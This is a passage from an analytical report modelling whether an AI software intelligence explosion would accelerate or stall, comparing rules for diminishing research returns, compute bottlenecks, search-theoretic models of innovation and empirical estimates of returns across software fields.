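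The later a loop starts, the less headroom it has left. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, projects that software will become between 1,000 and 100 million times more efficient (3 to 8 OOMs) by 2035, even if AI never fully automates the research. If r is now 1.7 and the ceiling is 14 OOMs away, as in the median gradual-boost case, the straight line would bring r down to 1.3 after 3 OOMs and 0.7 after 8. Under GATE's function, r would still be about 1.4 after 8 OOMs (own calculations). A loop that began in 2035, after 8 OOMs of progress, could therefore slow from the start under the straight line but accelerate under GATE's function.

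## Can returns fall long before software nears a ceiling?

In every rule so far, r falls because software nears its ceiling. But r equals p/β, so it also falls if p does. In a software-only loop, AI labour grows while the stock of chips for experiments stays the same. If AI researchers spend a growing share of their time waiting for experiments, p falls, and r can drop below 1 while software is still many OOMs below its ceiling.

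Forethought's straight-line model rules this out by assumption, because it gives thinking a constant weight of α = 0.5 however scarce experiments become. Economists relax that assumption with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

R = [α L^ρ + (1 − α) C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is research input, L is labour and C is experiment compute, as before. The new parameter, ρ (rho), sets how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 0 the formula reduces to Forethought's. Above 0 the inputs are substitutes, so enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. Below 0 they are complements, and a fixed stock of chips caps research input however much labour there is. Many papers instead quote the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ) and is below 1 for complements.

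### How scarce experiments lower r

Labour's share is the percentage by which research input rises when labour rises by 1%. For the CES function it is

α L^ρ / [α L^ρ + (1 − α) C^ρ]

and p is λ times this share. When ρ is negative, the share shrinks as labour outgrows compute.

Suppose thinking and experiments have equal shares on the day AI takes over the research, and ρ is −0.2. Labour then grows in step with software, S, measured relative to that first day, so

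r = 2r₀ / (1 + S^0.2)

After one OOM of software progress, labour's share has fallen from 50% to 39%, and an r that started at 1.2 has fallen to 0.93. The value of r falls to 1 when S reaches (2r₀ − 1)^5, which is 0.7 OOMs for an r₀ of 1.2 and 2.9 OOMs for an r₀ of 2.4. Although this example has no ceiling, r reaches 1 sooner than under the straight-line rule with a ceiling 11 OOMs away, where it takes 1.8 and 6.4 OOMs.

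| ρ | σ | Most that unlimited labour can multiply research input | OOMs before acceleration ends, r₀ = 1.2 | OOMs before acceleration ends, r₀ = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 times | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 times | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| −0.05 | 0.95 | about a million times | 2.9 | 11.6 |

*Own calculation: equal shares on the first day, fixed compute, no ceiling.*

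Software keeps improving after acceleration ends, and progress slows much more gently than it would near a ceiling. With Forethought's eightfold initial jump and ρ at −0.2, software would still gain about 5.7 orders of magnitude in the first year (own calculation).

The assumption that shares are equal on the first day favours the loop, and it may fit a company staffed by people better than one staffed by AI. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. If the shares are equal with human staff and labour then grows a thousandfold, a ρ of −0.2 cuts labour's share to 20% before the loop begins. An r of 1.2 would then start at 0.48, and even an r of 2.4 at 0.96, so neither loop would accelerate (own calculation).

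### What AI companies' spending shows

Hardly anyone has tried to measure σ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, start from the same law of motion and work out when software growth becomes explosive on fixed hardware. Rewritten with β and p, their conditions are:

- If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β.
- If σ is exactly 1, p must exceed β, which is the familiar condition that r is above 1.
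- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, so that each discovery makes the next one easier.

They find the last condition fairly implausible, since it would also let a constant number of human researchers cause an explosion. But their conditions are for growth that accelerates without end, and a loop with σ below 1 can still accelerate for a while, as in the table.

When σ is above 1, labour's share instead rises towards 100%, so p rises towards λ and r towards λ/β. With Forethought's medians, r would rise from 1.2 towards 2.4. If r fell in a straight line from 2.4 to zero at a ceiling 11 OOMs away, acceleration would end after 6.4 OOMs, compared with 1.8 if it started at 1.2 (own calculation).

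To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations from between 2014 and 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. If a company minimizes its costs, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute should raise its compute per employee by σ percent. They estimate σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

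Their other version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. These experiments have become more expensive even though computation has become cheaper, because the models have grown so much. The estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

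The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates, even though one would easily allow a self-accelerating loop and the other would rule it out. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The assumption of a constant ratio most weakens the version based on frontier experiments, because it fixes the number of those experiments in advance. The data therefore can't show companies running fewer of them as they became more expensive.

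The estimate of 2.58 is also less secure than its standard error suggests. Whitfill and Wu say their checks all gave qualitatively similar results, but pricing compute another way lowers the estimate to 0.89. A value below 1 would make the inputs complements, though 0.89 is within about one standard error of 1. If 0.89 is correct, acceleration would end after 1.2 OOMs for an r₀ of 1.2 (own calculation). Using only data from 2020 onwards gives an estimate of 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67.

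### The case for less than one order of magnitude

Without a good estimate for AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett borrow from other industries in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They accept that if research needed only researchers, a software-only singularity would be about as likely as not. But they think research also needs data from experiments. Of the software fields they have studied, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, both roughly 3 to 4 times a year. They also point out that programming libraries and AI coding tools have already automated much of the programming in research without causing an explosion.

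Erdil and Barnett take their elasticity of substitution from a study of American manufacturing, which put it at 0.7 between labour and capital. They say this would make a software-only singularity end within one order of magnitude (OOM). They don't show the calculation, but the CES example gives a similar answer. With σ at 0.7, acceleration lasts 0.3 OOMs for an r₀ of 1.2, less than one OOM for any r₀ below about 1.8, and 1.4 OOMs for an r₀ of 2.4 (own calculations). So their limit is reasonable if AI research resembles manufacturing. They concede that the evidence is poor and that AI research could be an exception.

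In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson replies mostly that AI research doesn't resemble manufacturing. In studies of factories, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by a factor of about two, while the loop would change it by many orders of magnitude. Those studies also measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as their company's best.

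Bottlenecks appear weaker in estimates that cover longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested this is because firms eventually invent methods suited to whatever they have plenty of, which takes people years or decades. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. They might, for example, design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, or improve the tools around a model instead of the model itself, and only one such approach has to avoid the bottleneck.

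Davidson's most concrete argument concerns the cap on how much unlimited superintelligent labour could speed up software progress. At σ = 0.7, the cap is only about six times. Davidson finds any cap below 10 implausible and doubts caps below 30, so the note's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. This calculation leaves out duplicated effort. Including it, with Forethought's λ of 0.6, lowers the cap at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to 8, and the cap then exceeds 30 only if ρ is above about −0.12 (own calculation). If Davidson's intuition about the cap is right, the bottleneck is weaker than the note concludes. But that intuition comes from thinking about the problem and talking to AI researchers, and Davidson allows that a sceptic could accept a low cap.

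Another objection is that research needs experiments rather than chips, and software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. If labour and experiments both double with each doubling of software efficiency, research input doubles too, whatever the value of ρ, and the bottleneck disappears. Then p equals λ, and Forethought's medians give a constant r of 2.4 (own calculation).

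Returns could fall early if researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, because better algorithms don't change how many of those fit on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson responds that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer such experiments over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. This is good evidence against a σ near zero, but weaker evidence about fixed hardware, because bigger machines may have kept making new discoveries possible. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms for the main training run improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. A literature survey by a University of Chicago team, described in an Epoch AI article, similarly found that the largest algorithmic advances took a lot of compute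 to develop and validate. But Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and may get better at it.

Davidson concludes that compute probably won't block the early stages of an explosion but could well do so after a few OOMs. He puts the chance of gaining at least 5 OOMs in under a year on fixed hardware at 10–40%. In his note's graphs, values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until AI labour is several OOMs above the human contribution. But the graphs show the pace of progress, and whether a loop accelerates depends on how steeply research input rises with labour. With ten times the labour, research input is only 12% lower at ρ = −0.2 than at ρ = 0, but r has already fallen by 23%, enough to take it from 1.2 to below 1 (own calculation).

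### Other shortages

Compute is the best-studied bottleneck, but any input that fails to grow with AI labour can lower p in the same way. Data may be one such input. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet data is on course to become too small after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Models can partly replace this data by learning from their own successful attempts at problems, which works best where a computer can check the answer. AI research is closer to that case than biology is. A data shortage might therefore let the loop continue but produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most economically valuable work.

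Tasks that AI cannot yet do are another possible bottleneck. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that such tasks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough, although its model also lets AI boost the rest of the economy. Tadepalli reaches a related conclusion for software alone, but leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training. The 49% chance of an explosion therefore doesn't account for those shortages.

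AI may also be much better at improving some parts of its software than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts". Suppose the software needs two processes, one using 90% of the compute and the other 10%. If AI can improve only the first, overall efficiency can rise at most tenfold (one OOM), even if both processes are far from their own limits. Progress then stalls unless AI learns to improve the second.

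Using so many researchers at once is also difficult. A λ of 0.6 allows for duplicated work but still implies that a large enough team could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this can't be right. For example, no number of today's engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to test one change before they can design the next. Trammell's model therefore adds "parallelization technology", the tools for dividing up research and combining the results, and limits the pace of progress by whichever is scarcer, researchers or these tools.

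If the tools improve as fast as the workforce grows, nothing changes. If they improve more slowly, the loop may still explode, but later, or it may settle into faster but steady exponential growth. Suppose the number of researchers a project can usefully employ doubles m times for each doubling of software. Once a project reaches that limit, r is multiplied by m, so a loop with an r of 1.2 keeps accelerating only if m is above 0.83 (own calculation). Nobody has measured m. Trammell expects a large one-off gain from switching to AI researchers, who can share code and experiment logs without years of training, but sees no reason for the limit to disappear after that.

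METR (2026), a note by two co-authors of Cunningham and colleagues' paper, reviews most of these shortages and doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. It concludes that an extended and rapid acceleration remains possible.

### How long one trip round the loop takes

The generation time, which is the time one trip round the loop takes, can hold back software progress even if r stays above 1. Ord proves that software can become infinite by a finite date only if the gains from successive trips add up without limit and the generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many trips fit into a finite period.

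Exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. If each trip takes half as long as the last, infinitely many trips take only twice as long as the first, so even a constant gain per trip is enough for a singularity. If the nth trip takes 1/n as long as the first, the total time grows without limit, and no finite gain per trip will produce a singularity.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and improving the main training run takes months. An AI can redesign the tools and prompts around a model in seconds, but these are a tiny part of what makes AI better at research, and Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Forethought's retraining variant has no minimum training time, because it lets training time halve whenever the pace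 doubles. Chan and colleagues mention improvements after the main run as another way to avoid a minimum, but say it is unclear how far either these or more efficient training can go.

However, a minimum generation time ends acceleration only if the gain per generation also stops growing. Without a minimum, the constant-r loop with r = 1.2 reaches infinity after 11 months. If developers can put a better AI to work only every three months, about the length of a long training run today, the loop still accelerates, with software gaining 1.5 OOMs in the first three months of the year and 2.2 in the last three. But the total after a year is 7.3 OOMs instead of infinity (own calculation).

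### Would a fitted ceiling rule count these effects twice?

Modellers estimate today's r from years in which developers added chips at least as fast as staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about 3.3 times a year for chips and 2 to 3 times for staff. Those years provide little evidence of what happens when labour grows faster than compute. A straight line from today's r to zero at the ceiling therefore omits the compute bottleneck, and a modeller who believes in both the ceiling and the bottleneck has to add the bottleneck separately.

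| Rule | r₀ = 1.2, no bottleneck | r₀ = 1.2, ρ = −0.05 | r₀ = 1.2, ρ = −0.2 | r₀ = 2.4, no bottleneck | r₀ = 2.4, ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| GATE's function, β lowered to fit r₀ | 6.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 9.0 | 2.6 |
| Hard stop | 11 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 11 | 2.9 |

*Own calculation: OOMs before acceleration ends, with a ceiling 11 OOMs away, p = 0.3 at the start and equal shares on the first day.*

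When ρ is −0.2, r falls below 1 before the ceiling has much effect, so the choice of ceiling rule hardly changes where r crosses 1. When r₀ is 1.2, even a ρ of −0.05, which is almost indistinguishable from Forethought's assumption of 0, removes more than half of the acceleration that GATE's function allows.

Forethought lowers r once, from about 4 to 3, because compute will stop growing. This changes r's starting value but not how r falls afterwards, and the cut may be too small. If labour and compute have equal weights, and compute grew at least as fast as labour, then at least half of past progress came from compute. Halving r instead, and keeping the paper's later steps, would bring it to about 0.8 at full automation rather than 1.2 (own calculation). A smaller cut could still be right if many improvements need few experiments.

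The paper's last step lowers r from 1.7 to 1.2, partly because returns diminish more steeply in most other fields. If shortages of equipment or experiments caused some of that steepness, the step attributes part of the bottleneck's effect to a ceiling, and counting the bottleneck separately would count that part twice.

The risk would be much greater for a rule fitted to the loop itself. Suppose there is no ceiling, ρ is −0.2, and observers measure r at the start and again after one OOM. They would see r fall by 23%, and a straight line through the two points would reach zero at 4.4 OOMs (own calculation). That line would already include the full effect of the bottleneck, so adding a separate term for compute would count it twice. The line would also wrongly imply that progress stops at 4.4 OOMs. Software on the same chips would pass that point and keep improving, at a slowly falling rate.

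## Does any theory of research favour one shape?

None of the ceiling rules comes from a theory of how researchers find better methods, though economists have one. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) treats each idea as a random draw from a distribution of possible techniques, and producers use the best one found so far. Kortum wanted to explain why American productivity growth stayed roughly constant over four decades while the number of researchers rose sixfold. In the model, each success sets a higher record, so the next success takes more draws.

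For AI software, a draw is a candidate method for building or running AI, and its quality is the efficiency it would give. How quickly r falls then depends on the upper tail of the distribution, or how rare the best methods are.

### From the tail to r

Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proves a general theorem about the best of many draws. Daily temperatures show the idea. If the climate has no trend, the chance that tomorrow will be the hottest of 1,000 days is 1 in 1,000, whatever the distribution of temperatures looks like. Let T(S) be the probability that a single draw beats software of efficiency S. After K draws, and ignoring luck, the best draw satisfies

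T(S) = 1/K

The theorem also covers distributions with a maximum, so it still applies if software has a ceiling.

Jones describes the tail by its elasticity, η (eta), which is the percentage by which T falls when S rises by 1%. If researchers make 1% more draws, T must fall by 1%, so S rises by 1/η percent. Suppose each unit of research labour buys one draw. Then

r = 1/η

This formula and those that follow are this report's own working from Jones's results.

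In a Pareto distribution, η is the same at every level, so r never changes. If r is 1.2, a method twice as good as the current best always takes about 1.8 times as many draws to find. An earlier working paper, Kortum (1994), *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, shows that only a Pareto tail makes the average improvement the same percentage at every level. But Kortum chose this tail because it reproduces steady growth, so his choice isn't independent evidence that r is constant.

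| Upper tail of the distribution | What happens to r as software improves | Ceiling? |
|---|---|---|
| Log-Pareto | Rises in proportion to the logarithm of efficiency | No |
| Pareto | Stays constant | No |
| Lognormal | Falls slowly, in inverse proportion to the logarithmic distance from a typical method | No |
| Exponential | Halves with each doubling of efficiency | No |
| Normal | Falls to a quarter with each doubling | No |
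| Pareto with a maximum | Stays nearly constant, then falls to zero near the ceiling | Yes |
| Power of the headroom | Falls in a straight line to zero | Yes |

*Own working, partly from Jones's results.*

Three of these tails make r fall towards zero without any ceiling. If efficiency is lognormal and software is already 10 OOMs better than a typical method, an r of 1.2 would fall to 1 after another 2 OOMs. The straight line, with a ceiling 11 OOMs away, gives a similar 1.8 OOMs. The difference is larger after 11 more OOMs, when r would be 0.57 under the lognormal tail and zero under the straight line. So a measured fall in r wouldn't by itself show that software was nearing a limit.

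We can probably dismiss the exponential and normal tails, at least in this simple form. With an exponential tail, the 700-fold gain in efficiency since GPT-2 would have cut r by the same factor, and progress would have almost stopped.

The simplest way to add a ceiling is to keep the Pareto tail and remove every method above some maximum. If r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 11 OOMs away, acceleration then lasts for about 10 OOMs (own calculation). That is close to the 9.7 OOMs under the logistic factor and far more than the 1.8 under the straight line.

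### What the straight line requires

To get a straight line, we need a tail that thins out all the way to the ceiling. Let h again be the headroom in natural-log units, and suppose the chance of beating the current best is proportional to a power of it:

T ∝ h^q

A 1% gain in software reduces h by 0.01, which lowers T by q/h percent. So η is q/h, and

r = h/q

This is the straight-line rule, since r is proportional to the remaining headroom. In the median case h starts at 25.3 and r at 1.2, so q is about 21. The density of methods (the number at each level of log efficiency) falls with an exponent one lower, about 20.

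A power of 20 makes good methods very rare. Of all the methods better than the software in use when AI takes over the research, only about one in two million would get halfway to the ceiling, and one in 10^22 would come within one OOM of it. The first figure is the straight line's effort law in another form.

These odds treat every hour of labour as a fresh draw. In Forethought's model, parallel researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for experiments, so doubling cumulative labour multiplies the useful draws by only 2^0.3. The power then drops to about 6. One in 80 better methods would get halfway to the ceiling, and one in 4 million would come within an order of magnitude of it (own calculations). The rarity of near-ceiling methods therefore depends heavily on p, which nobody has measured well.

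A high power could arise if researchers chose every part of a method at random together. If the method had 20 independent design choices, each with a best setting, the chance that all 20 were good at once would fall roughly as the 20th power of the headroom near the ceiling. But researchers change one part, keep the change if it helps, and move on to another.

The size of real improvements supports the same conclusion. If all software came from one pool of complete methods, a typical new record would roughly triple efficiency when r is 1.2 (own calculation). *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes a public contest to train a small language model to GPT-2's level as fast as possible. Over 77 records since May 2024, the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.4, so the average record cut it by only about 4%. Kortum avoids predicting overly large jumps by giving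 each product in the economy its own best technique, and a model of software probably needs to do something similar.

### Searching with a map

The simple search model also assumes that a draw reveals nothing about any other draw. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, points out that AI could not then help innovation, because only tests could reveal which ideas work. In a software-only loop, the chips available for experiments would limit the pace of progress, and extra AI researchers would add almost nothing. If the landscape has structure, so that researchers can infer from past results where to look next, AI could help a great deal. A loop driven by labour therefore requires some structure, and with structure nobody has to test 10^22 methods to find the best one.

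Jones adds a different kind of structure by letting researchers combine ideas. If each ingredient can be in or out, every new one doubles the number of possible recipes, so ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes and twenty make about a million. If researchers evaluate new ingredients in proportion to their labour, even a thin tail gives a constant r, which is 1 for an exponential tail and 0.5 for a normal one (own working from Jones's results).

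Jones recalls the economist George Akerlof asking whether most of these recipes aren't "like chicken ice cream". Jones replies that people can evaluate so many because they can reject the bad ones quickly, much as chess grandmasters ignore most legal moves.

Combining ideas can't raise a ceiling, but it changes how r moves as efficiency approaches it. If T is a power of the headroom, the remaining headroom halves each time researchers add a certain fixed number of ingredients. Starting from the first ingredient, r rises until about 63% of the headroom has gone, then falls to zero (own working). The same tail can therefore give a straight line or a hump, depending on how researchers search it.

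### Several technologies, several ceilings

Suppose software efficiency is the product of four factors: the model's architecture, training data, post-training (the tuning after the main training run) and running costs. Researchers divide their time equally among them, and each factor contributes 0.3 to an initial r of 1.2. Each factor improves with constant returns until it hits a hard ceiling. Running costs have 1 OOM of headroom, post-training has 2, architecture 3 and data 5. These figures are invented, but they add up to the usual 11 OOMs.

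| Total gain in software | Factors still improving | r | Straight line at the start of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 OOMs | All four | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 4 to 7 OOMs | Post-training, architecture, data | 0.9 | 0.76 |
| 7 to 9 OOMs | Architecture, data | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| 9 to 11 OOMs | Data | 0.3 | 0.22 |

*Own calculation.*

Acceleration ends after 4 OOMs, when running costs reach their ceiling, although the other three factors can still improve by a combined 7 OOMs. The pace of progress then drops by a quarter, or by about 18% if the researchers who worked on running costs move to the other factors and p is 0.3.

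With hundreds of components instead of four, the steps blend into a curve. If all the components start with the same returns, the shape of that curve depends only on how the headroom is spread among them:

| Spread of headroom across components | Share held by the top tenth | Resulting rule for r |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 10% | Hard stop |
| Uniform, from zero to a maximum | 19% | Curve, k = 1/2 |
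| Exponential | 33% | Straight line |
| Pareto-like, with a few very large | 53% | Curve, k = 2 |

*Own working: each component has constant returns up to its own hard ceiling.*

This gives the straight line a more natural basis than a single pool of methods does, because no component needs a strange distribution. The straight line appears if most parts of AI software are fairly close to their limits and a few have several times the average headroom. If the headroom is more concentrated than that, r falls early, as Davidson has come to suspect. Asking engineers how much room is left in each part of their software would be easier than estimating the shape of r directly, although their answers would still be guesses.

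The calculation assumes that gains in different parts multiply. If each part instead uses its own share of the compute, as in the earlier example of two processes, a part that can no longer be improved limits the overall gain. Returns would then fall sooner than the table implies.

Cunningham and Shetty doubt that any single number can describe the state of AI research. In their model, ideas are apples on a tree, and an AI agent can pick only those below a certain height. It quickly picks those, and more agent labour then achieves little until a better model can reach higher. Agents therefore face falling returns even where human researchers have a constant r. Two equally efficient algorithms may also leave an agent very different amounts to find, with many easy improvements in one that only humans have optimised and almost none in one that agents have already worked on.

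The loop sustains itself if enough discoveries lie just beyond the agents' current ability, because each round of discoveries has to improve the agents enough to make a larger round possible. In this model, r can rise and fall repeatedly as the agents move through levels of difficulty where discoveries are plentiful or scarce.

Cunningham and Shetty expect the tree to differ between parts of AI software. Improvements to the main training run may lie mostly near the top, since testing a change at full scale is expensive. Prompts and tools are cheaper to test, so agents may do well at improving them. Cunningham and Shetty call these guesses very heuristic, but they suggest that the loop would use up some parts of its headroom much faster than others.

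### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli splits AI progress in another way. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the amount of research a unit of computing power produces on those tasks. Each has its own version of r, and in the long run the loop accelerates only if both are above 1:

long-run r = the smaller of efficiency returns and capability returns

If only efficiency improves, AI does the tasks it can already do ever faster but still has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the same chips have to run all of them, so the supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

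Tadepalli's central estimate of capability returns is 3.45, compared with the 1.07 given earlier for efficiency. The higher figure is based on the length of the tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take people. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. Assuming longer tasks become rarer at a steady rate, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people.

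The uncertainty is large, but efficiency has lower returns than capability in 80% of the simulated cases. Capability returns are high enough while efficiency returns are too low in 37% of cases, and the reverse holds in only 7%.

Tadepalli keeps both returns constant, with no ceiling. Suppose instead that only efficiency has a ceiling, 11 OOMs away, and its returns fall in a straight line from 1.07. They drop below 1 after 0.7 OOMs, and in the long run no increase in capability can make up for that. If capability returns fell in a straight line instead, they would stay above 1 until 71% of the capability headroom was used up (own calculations). A nearby ceiling on efficiency is therefore much worse for the loop than an equally near ceiling on capability.

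Capability could also stop short at some share of tasks, a, if AI never learned to do the rest. However efficient AI became, research output could then never exceed

output of the human researchers alone / (1 − a)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. If AI could do only 90% of tasks, research output could rise at most about 370-fold, and at 99% the limit would be about 130,000-fold (own calculation). The acceleration would still end, but possibly after a lot of progress. If AI could do every task, humans would no longer be a bottleneck, and the outcome would depend only on efficiency returns. The ceiling rules in the earlier sections all describe that case.

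The weaker return determines the growth of research output only in the long run. Until then, growth depends on a weighted average of the capability and efficiency returns, minus a loss from spreading the chips over more tasks, and the weight gradually shifts to the weaker return. If software reached a ceiling before that shift was complete, strong capability returns could have sustained some acceleration even with efficiency returns below 1. Tadepalli's 49% may therefore differ from the chance of a temporary acceleration.

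Tadepalli defines efficiency unusually broadly, so that an AI that chooses research directions better than any person counts only as more efficient at that task. The cost of running a model and the quality of its judgement may have very different limits, so a single rule for how returns to "efficiency" research decline would still combine two technologies.

Ord makes a related criticism of models that measure software by efficiency alone. These models describe an "efficiency explosion", in which AI workers become more numerous but not more intelligent. Ord regards this as something of a lower bound, since AI could also do research that raises its intelligence.

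### New paradigms

Almost all of these models fix the set of methods in advance. The search models draw from one distribution, the component example has four known factors, and the apple tree never grows. A new paradigm, as different from today's AI as deep learning was from earlier approaches, would give researchers methods they couldn't sample before. Kortum suggests letting successful research create general knowledge that shifts the distribution, but leaves this to future work. Cunningham and Shetty say that each human discovery makes new discoveries by agents possible, but they leave this effect out to keep the model simple.

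Jones thinks a fixed distribution may be enough. Nobody could have invented the smartphone before the telephone, radio and semiconductors existed, but those inventions later became ingredients for new recipes. On this view, the set of possible technologies never changes, and researchers only gain access to more of it.

A new paradigm can also raise the ceiling that researchers are currently approaching, which may be much lower than the outermost limit on what a fixed stock of chips can do. No paradigm can raise that outermost limit. In the median straight-line case, r is 0.6 after 5.5 OOMs. If the power q stays the same, r returns to 1 when the headroom is back to 9.2 OOMs, so a new paradigm would have to add at least 3.7 OOMs to restart the acceleration (own calculation).

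That may overstate what a new paradigm has to achieve, because researchers would have done little work on it. Suppose the new paradigm overtakes the old one when it accounts for a tenth of all the labour ever spent on AI software. Doubling the work on it then adds 10% to the total. If its tail is as thick as the old one's, r measured against total labour would be ten times as high at first, and would fall back as work on the new paradigm accumulated (own working).

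The economist Teng asks whether recombining existing ideas crowds out fundamentally new ones or whether the growing number of combinations sustains progress. If AI researchers mostly recombined what they already knew, the loop could use up one set of methods very quickly without finding a new paradigm.

A modeller who adds new paradigms also has to check whether the ceiling already includes them. Forethought's range includes some allowance for them, which Davidson added because a reviewer pointed out that further fundamental improvements to learning might be possible. With such a ceiling, r could fall as gains from today's methods ran out, then rise again when researchers found the next paradigm, all before software reached the ceiling.

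## What evidence could tell the rules apart?

Theory allows r to follow almost any path, so we need measurements to choose between the rules. The most careful ones for software come from Epoch AI researchers Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024). In *Estimating Idea Production*, they fitted Jones's law of motion to five kinds of software and to US productivity.

Each estimate needs a record of efficiency and a record of research effort. Computer chess has the best data. For Stockfish, an open-source chess program, the data are 255 measurements of playing strength between 2013 and 2024, converted into efficiency, and a daily count of the tests that developers ran. The other four kinds of software have only one efficiency figure each, an average growth rate over 4 to 21 years, and the measure of effort is the number of authors who published on the subject. One figure can't determine the law's parameters,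 so each of these four estimates starts with a very broad guess, which gives r a 90% chance of lying between 0.03 and 37, and uses the figure to narrow it.

| Field | Period | r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers (programs that solve logic puzzles) | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
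| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer chess | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 |
| American productivity | 1948–2014 | 0.25 | 0.16–0.34 |

*The last two intervals are own calculations from the published standard errors. The one for American productivity assumes that research speeds up progress at all.*

Forethought's starting figure of 1.4 is the estimate for computer vision. Only SAT solvers have an interval entirely above 1, and the field with the best data has a central estimate below 1.

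Forecasters often estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort, a shortcut Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* For Stockfish, this gives 55% divided by 23%, or 2.4, which is three times the fitted value. The shortcut is reliable when efficiency and effort have both grown exponentially for a long time. It fails badly for a young project whose software improves while its staff stays constant, because dividing by zero effort growth makes r infinite.

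Returns diminish more steeply in most other fields. Nicholas Bloom and co-authors (2020) put r at about 0.32 for the American economy as a whole, which means cumulative research must grow almost ninefold to double productivity. In computer vision, it must grow only 1.6-fold to double efficiency (own calculations). Forethought assumes in its last adjustment to r that software will come to resemble the average field, but this comparison gives that assumption little support, because Erdil and colleagues found that a model in which research has no effect fits the Bloom data almost as well as one in which it does. Age alone doesn't seem to lower r either. SAT solving is decades older than deep learning, yet SAT solvers have the highest r in the table.

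### Why these estimates can't separate the rules

An average over a whole period gives a single value for r but doesn't show how r changes. To choose between the rules, researchers would have to measure r at least twice. For example, if r were 1.2 when the ceiling was 11 OOMs away, they could measure it again after 3 OOMs of progress.

| Rule | r after 3 OOMs | Fall in r | Largest standard error that would reveal the fall |
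|---|---|---|---|
| Curve, k = 2 | 0.63 | 47% | 23% |
| Straight line | 0.87 | 27% | 11% |
| Curve, k = 1/2 | 1.02 | 15% | 6% |
| GATE's function, β lowered to fit r₀ | 1.13 | 6% | 2% |
| Logistic factor or hard stop | 1.20 | 0% | none |

*Own calculation: p = 0.3. The last column is the standard error of each measurement at which the fall would be twice its own standard error.*

The standard error for chess is 18%, after a decade of frequent measurements. For computer vision it is about 33%, since the interval spans a factor of three (own calculations). Data as precise as those for chess could therefore reveal the steep early fall of the k = 2 curve, but not the decline of the straight line. At this distance from the ceiling, no realistic data could distinguish GATE's function from a hard stop.

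Even a large fall in r is hard to establish. In Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, r for computer hardware falls by about 40%, but the fall is about a third smaller if the estimate for graphics processors replaces the later figure.

More data wouldn't solve every problem. For example, nobody knows whom to count as a researcher. In a new field, the number of people on the leading projects starts low and often grows much faster than the number in the wider field. If the wider count is the right one, an estimate of r based on the leading projects starts too low and rises as the field matures, which could hide a real decline.

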